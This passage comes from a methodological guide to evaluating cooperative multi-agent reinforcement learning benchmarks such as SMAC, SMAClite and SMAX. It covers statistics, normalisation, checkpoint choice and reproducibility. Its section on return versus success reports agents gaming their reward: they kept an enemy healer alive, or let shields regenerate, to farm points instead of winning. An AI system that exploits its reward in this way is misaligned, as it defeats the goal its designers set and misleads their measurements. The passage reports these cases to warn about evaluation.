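5. Put the scores in a table with one row per training run and one column per scenario. Summarise the table with the interquartile mean (IQM) and a stratified bootstrap interval, and add three further statistics: the optimality gap, the probability of improvement and the performance profile.

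Gorsane and colleagues chose 32 episodes and 10,000 steps, which they call reasonable starting defaults, because those were the most common values in the papers they reviewed. The figure of ten runs comes from Agarwal and colleagues. The increase from 32 to 320 episodes follows Colas and colleagues, who wanted to compensate for measuring a single policy instead of averaging over several evaluations.

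Frequent evaluation takes a lot of compute. A run of 2 million steps includes 200 evaluations, or 6,400 episodes. If each battle lasts 100 steps, evaluation adds nearly a third to the number of simulated steps. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* kept the ten runs and 32 episodes but evaluated only after every 5 per cent of training.

### Episodes and training runs

Playing more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how good one trained team is. If the team's true win rate is $p$ and it plays $E$ independent episodes, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

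$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{E}}$$

At a true win rate of 50 per cent, the margin is about 17 percentage points for 32 episodes and 5.5 points for 320.

But the next training run may produce a much better or worse team. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true win rates of different runs, and let $w^2$ be the average variance of a single episode's result within a run. With $R$ runs of $E$ episodes each, the standard error of the average satisfies

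$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{w^2}{RE}$$

More episodes shrink only the second term. The table assumes an average win rate of 50 per cent and a $\tau$ of 15 points.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 320 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 32 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 320 | 4.8 |

Doubling the number of runs reduces the standard error more here than playing ten times as many episodes. With five runs, the standard error would still be 6.7 points even with unlimited episodes.

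A common mistake is to pool ten runs of 32 episodes and treat them as 320 independent battles. In this example, that would give a margin of 5.5 points instead of the true margin of about 11. The protocol's second step can lead to this mistake, because Gorsane and colleagues say to compute the interval at each evaluation over evaluation runs, by which they mean episodes. An interval for the algorithm has to be based on the ten run averages.

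The number of runs needed depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. The 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two runs, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five, and narrowed little after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30 per cent with 20 runs, because training occasionally failed altogether.

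On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm is consistent.

### What the interquartile mean leaves out

To find the IQM, sort the scores, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) spells out what to do when the number of scores $n$ isn't divisible by four. With $k = \lfloor n/4 \rfloor$ and the scores in ascending order,

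$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(j)}$$

With nine scores, this drops two from each end and averages the middle five.

Suppose eight training runs score 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 1 and 1. The first two have largely failed. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising those two scores to 0.7.

| Summary | Original scores | Without the two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.83 |
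| Median | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| IQM | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The IQM is the same whether a quarter of the runs fail or none do. This is useful if the failures are flukes that would otherwise dominate the average. But someone who can train only once needs to know that training has a one-in-four chance of producing a useless team.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM mainly because it is more precise than the median, which single-agent papers often used. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from the results. With the median, they needed about 25 runs to establish a 25 per cent improvement and about 100 to establish a 10 per cent improvement. They needed far fewer runs with the IQM.

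The protocol's IQM pools the runs from all scenarios before dropping the lowest and highest quarters, which may then consist mostly of runs on the hardest and easiest scenarios. This can considerably change the measured gap between algorithms. In the 2019 SMAC results, with each of the 14 scenarios treated as one score, QMIX leads VDN by 12 points on the mean, 20 points on the IQM and half a point on the median.

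The IQM gives QMIX its largest lead because the three scenarios where it most outperforms VDN fall in the middle half of its scores, so they count for three-eighths of the IQM but only three-fourteenths of the mean. The median depends only on the seventh and eighth scores, which are 70 and 85 for QMIX and 70 and 84 for VDN. All three summaries are correct, so researchers who report only one should choose it before seeing the results.

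Castro recommends relying less on aggregate scores and analysing each game separately. This advice suits cooperative benchmarks, whose scenarios often require different abilities. But results for single scenarios are noisier, and a researcher who looks at 14 of them will probably find a few that favour the new algorithm by chance.

### Stratified bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would change if the researcher repeated the experiment. For the pooled IQM, the steps are:

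1. For each scenario, draw ten runs at random from the ten available, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM of the resulting table.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

The procedure is "stratified" because it resamples within each scenario, so every scenario keeps its share of the table.

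Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of one algorithm. With ten runs per game, 95 per cent intervals for the IQM contained the true value about as often as they should, but with three runs they contained it too rarely. Those intervals pooled scores from 26 games, whereas a comparison on six SMAC scenarios has fewer than a quarter as many scores for the same number of runs per task. For the mean score on a single game, 20 to 30 runs were barely enough, and the intervals for many games were still too narrow.

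The interval also reflects only the variation between training runs on the same scenarios. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, the intervals became much wider. A method with a narrow interval on six scenarios could therefore still perform differently on six others.

To compare two algorithms, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference between their averages. Suppose one leads by 15 points and each average has a standard error of 5 points. The two 95 per cent intervals overlap, since each extends nearly 10 points either way. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the data favour the leader.

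Using the same seeds doesn't turn two algorithms' runs into matched pairs, or even make one algorithm repeat its own results. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because calculations on graphics processors don't always run in the same order. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a 2026 study, compares its variants seed by seed, but its 50 seeds per variant are enough for a reliable comparison even if the pairing adds nothing.

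#### Uncertainty is not variation

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) explains that a confidence interval shows how precisely the researcher knows an algorithm's average performance. The interval shrinks as the number of runs grows, while the differences between runs stay as large as before. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the algorithm is reliable, though readers often take it that way.

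Researchers trained PPO and soft actor-critic 100 times each on single-agent robot-control tasks. Only about a third of the resulting performance distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Many were lopsided, and some had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that didn't. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, 30 per cent of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

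Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. With only ten runs, the 5th percentile lies between the two worst runs, so plotting all ten scores is simpler and more informative.

### Profiles, gaps and pairwise comparisons

The performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that score higher. With $M$ scenarios and $N$ runs per scenario,

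$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

In the example of eight runs, 75 per cent score above 0.5, 50 per cent above 0.8 and 25 per cent above 0.95. The curve shows the two failures because it has already fallen to 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.2. An algorithm whose curve lies above another's at every threshold does better on any reasonable summary of the pooled scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that curves usually cross on benchmarks with many tasks, so which algorithm ranks higher can depend on the choice of summary.

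The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

$$\text{OG} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(0,\ \gamma - x_{m,n})$$

The optimality gap counts scores above the target as equal to it, so one very high score can't compensate for several poor ones. For the eight runs, the gap is 0.32, which is 1 minus the mean because no score exceeds 1. The same is true whenever normalisation keeps every score between 0 and 1, as the protocol's does. The gap is still worth reporting next to the IQM because it includes the failed runs.

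The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm X beats a random run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen scenario. To calculate it, pair every run of X with every run of Y on the same scenario, and count a tie as half a win. If X has $N$ runs and Y has $K$, and X wins $W_m$ pairings and ties $D_m$ on scenario $m$, then

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{W_m + D_m/2}{NK}$$

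Suppose algorithm X scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in three runs on one scenario, and algorithm Y scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. X scores higher in six of the nine pairings, so the probability that a randomly chosen run of X beats a randomly chosen run of Y is 0.67, although Y has the higher mean (0.60 to 0.57).

Probability of improvement ignores the margin between two runs, which causes problems on saturated scenarios, where both algorithms win nearly every battle. A run that wins 320 of 320 battles beats one that wins 319, and this comparison counts as much as one between win rates of 90 and 10 per cent. Exact ties pull the result towards one half. If algorithm X always beats algorithm Y on four of 14 scenarios and always ties on the other ten, its probability of improvement is only 0.64.

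Even so, the statistic is a useful check on claims of progress. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, comparing pairs of algorithms in which the newer one was claimed to be better. For several pairs, the probability of improvement was only 50 to 70 per cent, and for one it was 40 to 50 per cent.

### Normalisation depends on the competition

Returns from different scenarios need a common scale before they can be averaged. The protocol sets the minimum and maximum of that scale from the returns of the algorithms being compared, so adding or removing one algorithm can change the scores of all the others.

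Suppose three algorithms have returns of 18, 16 and 15 on one scenario. The second scores $(16-15)/(18-15) = 0.33$. If a researcher adds a fourth algorithm with a return of 5, the second algorithm's score rises to $(16-5)/(18-5) = 0.85$, although its return is still 16.

This can also change which algorithm comes first overall. In the next example, D is a weak baseline that a researcher might or might not include.

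| Algorithm | Return, scenario 1 | Return, scenario 2 | Average score without D | Average score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 16 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| D | 5 | 6 | – | 0.00 |

Adding algorithm D to the comparison changes the leader from A to B. Normalisation divides the differences between algorithms on each scenario by the range of returns there, so a scenario counts for more when the returns are close together. D's poor result on scenario 1 widens the range from 3 to 13, which reduces A's two-point lead there from 2/3 to 2/13 after normalisation.

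Scenarios where every algorithm scores near the maximum are an extreme case. If all returns fall between 19.8 and 20, normalisation stretches a difference of 0.2 over the full scale from 0 to 1. That difference may be only noise, but it then counts as much as a real difference in another scenario.

*SACHI* (2026), which introduces a method for coordinating agents, sets the ends of its scoring scale using only the baselines' average returns. The new method therefore can't change the baselines' scores and can itself score above 1, but all the scores still depend on which baselines are chosen.

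Fixed reference points avoid the problem. Atari researchers usually scale scores so that a random player gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. A win rate already runs from 0 to 1, so SMAC studies don't need to normalise it. For benchmarks that report only returns, their designers could publish a minimum and maximum return for each scenario, which would also make scores comparable between papers.

### The best policy or the last one

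Performance in reinforcement learning often rises and then falls during training. If a team wins 90 per cent of its battles halfway through training and 20 per cent at the end, the protocol would report about 90 per cent, because it uses the best saved policy, or checkpoint. That figure is right for someone who can test the checkpoints and deploy the best one. Someone who wants to know whether training is stable, or whose agents will keep learning after deployment, needs the final score.

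Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate favours lucky results, and the 320 extra episodes correct for this. Suppose a team's true win rate stays at 50 per cent through 200 evaluations of 32 episodes each. The best of those evaluations will show a win rate of about 74 per cent on average, while a fresh set of 320 episodes will give an estimate of 50 per cent on average. A paper that reports only the highest point of its learning curve therefore tends to overstate the win rate.

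Agarwal and colleagues describe a case in which the scoring method changed a published ranking. An Atari algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's developers had reported its best result from ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested how well different rules find the best policy from a training run. They trained PPO 30 times on each of seven single-agent control tasks and used 500 starting states to estimate the true quality of every policy produced during training. One rule kept the last policy, another kept the policy with the best recent training scores, and a third kept the policy that did best in separate validation episodes.

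Selecting a policy by validation gave a better policy than either alternative in about 66 per cent of comparisons. The advantage depended on how far performance had fallen from its peak. After a severe fall, the policy selected by validation was better than the last policy in every comparison that was not a tie. On the most stable task, the last policy was good enough. The validation episodes added about 20 per cent to the resources needed for training, less than the protocol's evaluations add in 100-step battles. All seven tasks had a single agent, so results for teams may differ.

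Researchers can report both scores with little extra effort, and a large gap between them is a sign of unstable training. They should also say how they chose the best policy. Gorsane and colleagues describe it as the best on average over training runs, which could mean choosing one training step for all ten runs or choosing a step separately for each run.

Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints avoids rewarding a lucky peak or relying on a single evaluation. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* scores its runs this way. For its two DQN baselines, a typical run's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across the last 20 checkpoints, so a score from the final checkpoint alone would depend heavily on when training stopped.

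### When return and success diverge

The protocol bases its overall comparison on returns because every environment has them. But a return measures success only as well as the reward function does. As the first section showed, a SMAC team can lose every battle on 3s_vs_5z and still earn about 13 points out of a nominal maximum of 20. Teams can also earn more than 20.

In SMAClite, Michalski and colleagues' lightweight version of SMAC, the enemy army on MMM2 includes a Medivac, which heals other units but can't heal itself. They found that agents trained with MAPPO left the Medivac alive until last. The agents also stopped attacking damaged enemies so that it could heal them, then earned points for damaging them again. Their average return was 24.63.

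Normalising returns would make a team that won quickly look worse. If the weakest algorithm in the comparison returned 5 and the best returned 24.63, a team that won every battle with a return of exactly 20 would have a normalised score of only 0.76, even though its win rate would be 100%.

Agents in SMAC once did something similar. In an account collected by Dharna, Lu and colleagues in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Mikayel Samvelyan, one of SMAC's developers, recalls agents that could have killed enemy Protoss units but instead waited for the units' shields to regenerate, then attacked the shields again for more reward. The exploit was later patched, according to the account, which doesn't cover how common it was or how much return it produced.

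In 2023, Michalski and colleagues described the opposite problem in SMAC, where healing by the enemy reduced the team's reward. They suggest this could confuse agents in training and may explain why the best algorithms reached returns of only about 17.5 on MMM2. The two accounts probably describe different versions of the reward code. In either case, a SMAC return can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to winning.

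Returns above the nominal maximum are an easy warning sign to check for. Smaller distortions are harder to spot from the numbers, so researchers also need to watch some replays. On 3s_vs_5z, Michalski and colleagues saw that SMAClite agents with a respectable average return of 18.1 kited well at first but played less carefully when only a few Zealots remained, probably because the reward has no penalty for losing units.

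For SMAC, the win rate is a better basis than the return for comparing algorithms overall, but the return helps explain the win rate. If every algorithm has a win rate of zero on a scenario, the return can show which teams came closer, provided they earned it by making progress towards a win.

### Choosing additional measures

Final performance doesn't show how fast an algorithm learns, so a paper that claims faster learning needs a sample-efficiency curve, which plots the IQM at each evaluation against the number of training steps. The normalisation has to use the same reference points at every evaluation. Otherwise, an algorithm's curve can fall just because its competitors improved.

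If failed runs would have serious consequences, the paper should report how many runs failed, using a definition of failure that the researchers fixed in advance. Ten runs give only a rough idea of the failure rate. If the true rate is one in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance of seeing no failures in ten runs. When all ten runs succeed, the 95 per cent Wilson interval (a standard confidence interval for proportions) for the true success rate is 72 to 100 per cent. When all 50 succeed, as in one result in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the interval is 93 to 100 per cent.

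Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the worst 25 per cent of runs. If it pools runs from all scenarios, this mean mostly reflects the hardest scenarios, so it is a poor measure of reliability. Calculating it within each scenario separates reliability from scenario difficulty, but with ten runs per scenario it then depends on only two or three scores.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training $N$ times and keeping the best team is a different algorithm from training once, and that reporting the best of $N$ runs amounts to testing that algorithm only once. They are replying to researchers who say failed runs don't matter because users can train several times and keep the best team. If 30 per cent of runs fail independently, the best of three fails only 2.7 per cent of the time, but the procedure takes three times as much training. A fair comparison would also give the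 baseline three runs, and would repeat the whole procedure several times for both methods.

Robustness tests are necessary when a claim covers conditions that the agents didn't train on, such as new opponents or noisy observations. Researchers should test the teams from all ten training runs, because the team with the best ordinary score may be unusually robust or unusually fragile for that algorithm. They should report the scores under the new conditions as well as the drop. An algorithm that falls from 95 to 75 per cent loses more than one that falls from 60 to 55, but it still performs better under both conditions.

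## Reporting and reproducing results

Researchers have to run an experiment again to check its published win rate. They can repeat one training run exactly, with the same program and seed, or follow the published description and see whether they get about the same win rate. They can also study the same question with different code, perhaps in a different simulator, and see whether they reach the same conclusion. Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently for all of these, so it helps to say which kind of check they mean.

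| Check | What stays the same | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run | Code, settings, seed, software and hardware | The published program produced the published number |
| Reproducing a result | The algorithm, scenario and settings in the paper | The paper describes the details that matter |
| Reaching the same conclusion | The question | The conclusion doesn't depend on one program |

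### What a fixed seed secures

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, such as the network's initial weights, the agents' exploratory actions and chance events in battle. In principle, the same seed produces the same run every time. Michalski and colleagues tested SMAC's enemy AI with a fixed seed and found that battles do seem to repeat in this way.

Training is harder to repeat, even with the same seed, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If an agent rates two actions almost equally, a difference that small can change which one it picks. The battle then goes differently, the agents learn from different data,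 and the two runs diverge. This is why Agarwal and colleagues found little correlation between two sets of runs with the same seeds.

A change of software can have the same effect. SMAClite has an optional C++ module that speeds up the calculations units use to avoid collisions. Michalski and colleagues warn that units don't behave exactly the same way with and without it, because the two versions find neighbouring units differently.

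Repeating a training run exactly adds no evidence about the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm's training runs win 60 per cent of battles on average, but seed 7 happens to produce a team that wins 90 per cent. An exact repeat of seed 7 will give 90 per cent again, although a new seed would probably give much less. Repeating a run is still a good way to catch a missing file or a mistyped result.

A fixed start position secures even less, because it leaves the initial weights and exploration free to vary.

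### How close a second result should be

Someone who reproduces a result with new seeds shouldn't expect exactly the same number. Suppose the win rates of different training runs have a standard deviation of 15 points, and two laboratories each train the same algorithm five times under identical conditions. The standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$15\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 9.5$$

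A gap of up to about 19 points between the two laboratories would therefore be unremarkable. If ten laboratories ran the experiment, their highest and lowest averages would typically be about 21 points apart. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper gives the number of runs and how much their results varied.

### The many scores of QMIX

Gorsane and colleagues compared published scores for QMIX, the most popular algorithm in their survey, which appeared in 35 of the 75 papers. On several SMAC scenarios, the scores differed widely from paper to paper.

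On MMM2, differences in game version and training length explained some of the spread in reported results. But papers still disagreed after Gorsane and colleagues had matched both of these, along with every implementation and evaluation detail that the papers mentioned. The researchers show the remaining spread in a plot and attribute it to unreported details of the code or the evaluation, but they don't estimate how much each factor contributes.

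That is probably right for much of the spread, but some of it must be luck. SMAC papers typically use about five training runs, and ten identical experiments of that size could easily differ by 20 points. The choice of average also matters. About half of the SMAC results in the survey were medians, and for the eight example runs in "Measuring performance and uncertainty", the median was 82.5 per cent and the mean 68 per cent. Gorsane and colleagues also had to read some scores off published graphs, which adds errors of up to 5 per cent.

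Chance can't explain the largest discrepancies. On the same six difficult scenarios, QMIX averaged 44 per cent in Jo and colleagues' experiments and about 92 per cent in Hu and colleagues'. Jo and colleagues report a standard deviation of 10 points for their QMIX, far too small to account for a gap of about 48 points.

The most likely explanation is the settings. Jo and colleagues ran each baseline with its original developers' code. In Hu and colleagues' results, QMIX's win rate on five of the six scenarios averaged 29 per cent before they tuned it and 95 per cent afterwards. A score of 44 per cent is roughly what one would expect from QMIX without that tuning. Training length and game version may have contributed too.

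These discrepancies matter because most algorithms are never tested against each other in the same experiment. Gorsane and colleagues counted 150 algorithms in the 75 papers, and 73 per cent of them appeared in only one paper. To compare two of these, readers have to rely on a shared baseline, usually QMIX. Suppose one paper reports a win rate of 90 per cent for algorithm A and 80 for QMIX, and another reports 85 for algorithm B and 60 for QMIX. A has the higher win rate, but B has the larger lead over QMIX. The second paper may have used a harder version of the game, which would make B's win rate more impressive, or a badly tuned QMIX, which would exaggerate B's lead. Only an experiment that tests both algorithms under the same conditions can show which is better.

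### What papers leave out

Gorsane and colleagues also recorded which details each paper omitted.

| Detail | Papers without it (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 10 | 13% |
| How the paper averaged its runs | 21 | 28% |
| Number of training runs | 22 | 29% |
| Any measure of spread | 26 | 35% |
| Public code | 39 | 52% |
| Number of evaluation runs | 49 | 65% |
| Interval between evaluations | 55 | 73% |

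Only one of the 75 papers used a statistical test. The last row may overstate the problem, because researchers who score agents during training rather than in separate evaluations have no interval to report. But readers of the 26 papers with no measure of spread cannot judge whether a lead is larger than chance would produce.

Public code can fill many of these gaps. Hu and colleagues read the code of QMIX's successors and found that these methods had other advantages over QMIX. Raw results make reanalysis possible. The later six-scenario reanalysis used the scores of every training run in the 2019 SMAC study, which Samvelyan and colleagues had published.

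*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey with 29 papers published at leading conferences between April and December 2022. It reports that "metric reporting" fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent in 2022. According to the caption of the accompanying graph, this is the share of papers that report their evaluation runs, but it may refer to training runs. In the earlier survey, 35 per cent of papers gave the number of evaluation runs and 71 per cent gave the number of training runs, so a peak of 75 per cent fits training runs better.

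The fall is weak evidence of a trend, whichever of these the figure counts. If each year had about 30 papers, the standard error of the change would be about 12 percentage points, as large as the fall.

Other reporting practices changed little or improved. About a third of papers in both periods almost certainly omitted a measure of spread: 33.8 per cent of the earlier papers and 31 per cent of the new ones. Singh and colleagues describe these figures as the share that included one, but 65 per cent of the papers in the original survey did so. The share that didn't explain how they averaged their results fell from 28 per cent in the original survey to 20 per cent.

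QMIX's scores also continued to vary widely between papers in 2022. They agreed well only on easy scenarios such as 8m, where modern algorithms win nearly every battle.

### Four papers from 2026

Four recent papers illustrate current reporting, though they are not a survey: MARPO (Wu and colleagues), S2Q (Jo and colleagues), LEICA (Kim and colleagues) and LMAC (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026). Seungyul Han is an author of all but MARPO. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces LMAC, in which a large language model writes the code that determines what agents communicate to each other.

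| Method | Scenarios in the main comparison | Training runs per scenario | Number after "±" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARPO | 6 from SMAC-Hard | 5 | Standard deviation |
| S2Q | 6 hard SMAC battles, 4 SMAC battles that need communication, and football | 5 | Standard deviation |
| LMAC | 4 SMAC battles that need communication, 3 from SMACv2, 2 foraging, 2 football | 5 | Standard deviation |
| LEICA | 5 from SMAX | 8 | Standard error |

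All four papers report a measure of spread, but all use fewer than the ten training runs that Gorsane and colleagues recommend. Wu and colleagues used only three runs on SMACv2 and football.

Readers also have to check what "±" means. With five runs, a standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so the same results can look twice as uncertain in one paper as in another. In MARPO's results, the QPLEX baseline wins 5.7 per cent of battles on 3m, with a standard deviation of 19.3. If this were the standard deviation of five run averages, it could be at most about 13, which would require four runs at zero and one at 28.5 per cent. The reported value presumably includes variation between evaluations of the same run, so it would not measure only the spread between runs.

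Kim and colleagues test most thoroughly whether their algorithm's lead could be due to chance. They use a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels showing which algorithm produced each score and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. They also correct for making many comparisons.

Jo et al. and Bae et al. link to their code. Wu et al. do not link to their code or report the number of evaluation episodes or the StarCraft II version, so anyone reproducing their results would have to guess at several conditions.

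LMAC raises a problem that didn't arise in the surveys, because a commercial language model helped to design the method and its provider may change or withdraw it. Bae and colleagues name the exact version they used and run the model only before training. The communication rules it produces are ordinary code, so other researchers can reuse them without the model if the code is public. Bae and colleagues also repeated the design process with four other language models. Average win rates ranged from 80 to 83 per cent, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model.

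### Game versions

StarCraft II is a commercial game, and updates can change how its units move and fight. SMAC's developers warn in its documentation that performance isn't always comparable between versions of the game, and note that the results in the 2019 study come from version 4.6.2, not the later 4.10.

A small change to a unit can affect the result of a close battle. A Marine has 45 points of health and does 6 points of damage per shot, so one Marine needs eight shots to kill another. If an update raised the damage to 7, seven shots would be enough, and a team might have to learn a different way to divide its fire. The update would change the Dec-POMDP's transition probabilities $T$, so the scenario would be a different problem even though it kept its name.

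SMAC's own code has also changed, including a fix to stop agents from collecting reward by letting enemy shields regenerate. A full description of a scenario therefore includes the versions of both the game and the benchmark.

Results can disagree even when versions match. Gorsane and colleagues compared papers that had all trained QMIX for 2 million steps and found larger discrepancies than those due to the version. It is therefore better to rerun the baselines than to copy old scores into a new table, because those scores depend on the old version and on every unreported detail of the original runs.

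### What a reimplementation preserves

SMAClite rebuilds SMAC's battles in open-source code, so it does not need StarCraft II. Michalski and colleagues trained nine algorithms on six scenarios, with five runs each, using settings that Papoudakis and colleagues had published for SMAC. They compared the learning curves with those published for SMAC and found that the final ranking of the algorithms was largely the same. This supports the idea that conclusions about algorithms can hold in a different simulator.

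The returns were less similar. On 2s_vs_1sc, many algorithms reach the maximum of 20 in SMAC, but the best in SMAClite reached only about 15. Michalski and colleagues suggest that this is because SMAClite has no attack animations. In StarCraft II, the enemy Spine Crawler takes about a quarter of a second to strike, so a unit can dodge at the last moment, but in SMAClite attacks are instant. MAPPO, VDN and QMIX were the best three algorithms on MMM2 in both versions, but their returns were close to 25 in SMAClite and only about 17.5 in SMAC.

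Michalski and colleagues also moved one trained team from each scenario to SMAC without further training. For comparison, they did the same with a copy saved at the very beginning of training. The table shows mean returns.

| Scenario | Algorithm | Trained team in SMAClite | Trained team in SMAC | Untrained copy in SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | QMIX | 16.2 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 20.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
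| MMM2 | MAPPO | 24.6 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| corridor | MAA2C | 20.3 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL | 18.1 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| bane_vs_bane | IA2C | 19.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |

Training in SMAClite improved returns in SMAC on all six scenarios, and Michalski and colleagues conclude that the two environments require similar skills. The bane_vs_bane result adds little support for this conclusion, because even the untrained copy scored 19. On the other five scenarios, the trained teams' average return fell from 19.8 in SMAClite to 8.2 in SMAC. Some of the improvement over the untrained copies may come from general habits, such as attacking whatever is in range.

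The reasons for the fall differ by scenario. On corridor, the team learned to form a wall of Zealots, but StarCraft's Zerglings are much better at surrounding it than SMAClite's. On MMM2, part of the fall comes from the reward, because letting the enemy's Medivac heal its army earned the team extra points in SMAClite but lost it points in SMAC.

An algorithm's rank in SMAClite is therefore reasonable evidence of its rank in SMAC. But a trained team's score in one is poor evidence of its score in the other, so the two sets of scores don't belong in the same column of a table.

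SMAClite's gain in speed is modest. The pure Python version was slower than SMAC on all six scenarios, while the version with the C++ module took 17 to 51 per cent less time per step. On MMM2, simulating 10 million consecutive steps would take about 47 hours in SMAC and 28 hours in the C++ version. SMAClite needs about 100 megabytes of memory, compared with 600 for SMAC, so more copies fit on one machine.

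### Running battles on accelerators

SMAX speeds up experiments by running the battles on the graphics processor (GPU). It uses JAX, a library that compiles numerical Python code for GPUs and similar chips. In SMAC, the game usually runs on the main processor while the networks learn on the GPU. With SMAX, a GPU can simulate many battles at once and train the agents on them without transferring the data to another processor. Rutherford and colleagues report that training with their JAX software was about 14 times faster than existing code for a single run, and up to 12,500 times faster when they trained many runs at once. These figures are for the software suite that includes SMAX, so they don't measure SMAX against SMAC on every scenario.

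Faster simulation makes it practical to do enough training runs. Kim and colleagues' main experiment compares nine methods on five scenarios, at three levels of variety in the opponents, with eight runs each. That comes to 1,080 training runs and 10.8 billion steps. SMAC took roughly a hundredth of a second per step on Michalski and colleagues' computer. At that speed, the simulation alone would take more than three years if the steps ran one after another.

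SMAX is a different environment from SMAC, even where the scenarios share a name. Kim and colleagues describe 10m_vs_11m as a standard super-hard task in SMAX, whereas the 2019 study graded it as easy in SMAC, and QMIX won 97 per cent of battles there. Jo and colleagues tested 5m_vs_6m in SMAC and Kim and colleagues tested it in SMAX, so their win rates aren't comparable. Running thousands of battles in parallel can also mean fewer policy updates for the same number of steps.

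### What software libraries standardise

Shared libraries leave each team with fewer details to get right on its own. Samvelyan and colleagues released PyMARL alongside SMAC, with working versions of QMIX and other algorithms, and Papoudakis and colleagues later extended it as EPyMARL. Michalski and colleagues used EPyMARL for their experiments, so its algorithms could run on SMAClite with published settings.

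BenchMARL, which Bettini, Prorok and Moens released in 2023, covers more of the experiment. It runs different algorithms, networks and environments through one interface and keeps their settings in configuration files, so a researcher can change the algorithm without changing the rest. It also saves results in a format suited to the statistics that Gorsane and colleagues recommend.

Researchers who use the same library still choose their own scenarios, training budget and tuning effort. Singh and colleagues point out that QMIX's published scores continued to vary widely even after researchers had common code in EPyMARL and a common benchmark in SMAC. Two studies that use the same library also share its bugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies that use independently written code.

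### A reporting checklist

- **Versions.** Give the full StarCraft II version and the version of the benchmark's code. SMAC's 2019 results aren't always comparable with results from later versions of the game.
- **Simulator.** Name it next to every scenario, because 10m_vs_11m is easy in SMAC and super hard in SMAX.
- **Baselines.** Rerun them and publish their settings. QMIX averaged 44 per cent in one paper and 92 per cent in another on the same six scenarios.
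- **Training.** State the number of steps, parallel environments and policy updates. Differences in training length explained part of the disagreement over MMM2.
- **Runs.** Report how many there were and the score of each. Ten identical experiments with five runs each can differ by 20 points.
- **Spread.** Say whether "±" is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and whether it describes runs or evaluations. MARPO's 19.3 can't be the spread of five run averages.
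- **Evaluation.** Give the interval, the number of episodes and the rule for averaging. Most of the 75 papers omitted at least one of these.
- **Code and raw results.** Publish both, with the seeds, library versions and any code that a language model generated. More than half of the 75 papers had no public code, so readers couldn't look up what the text left out.
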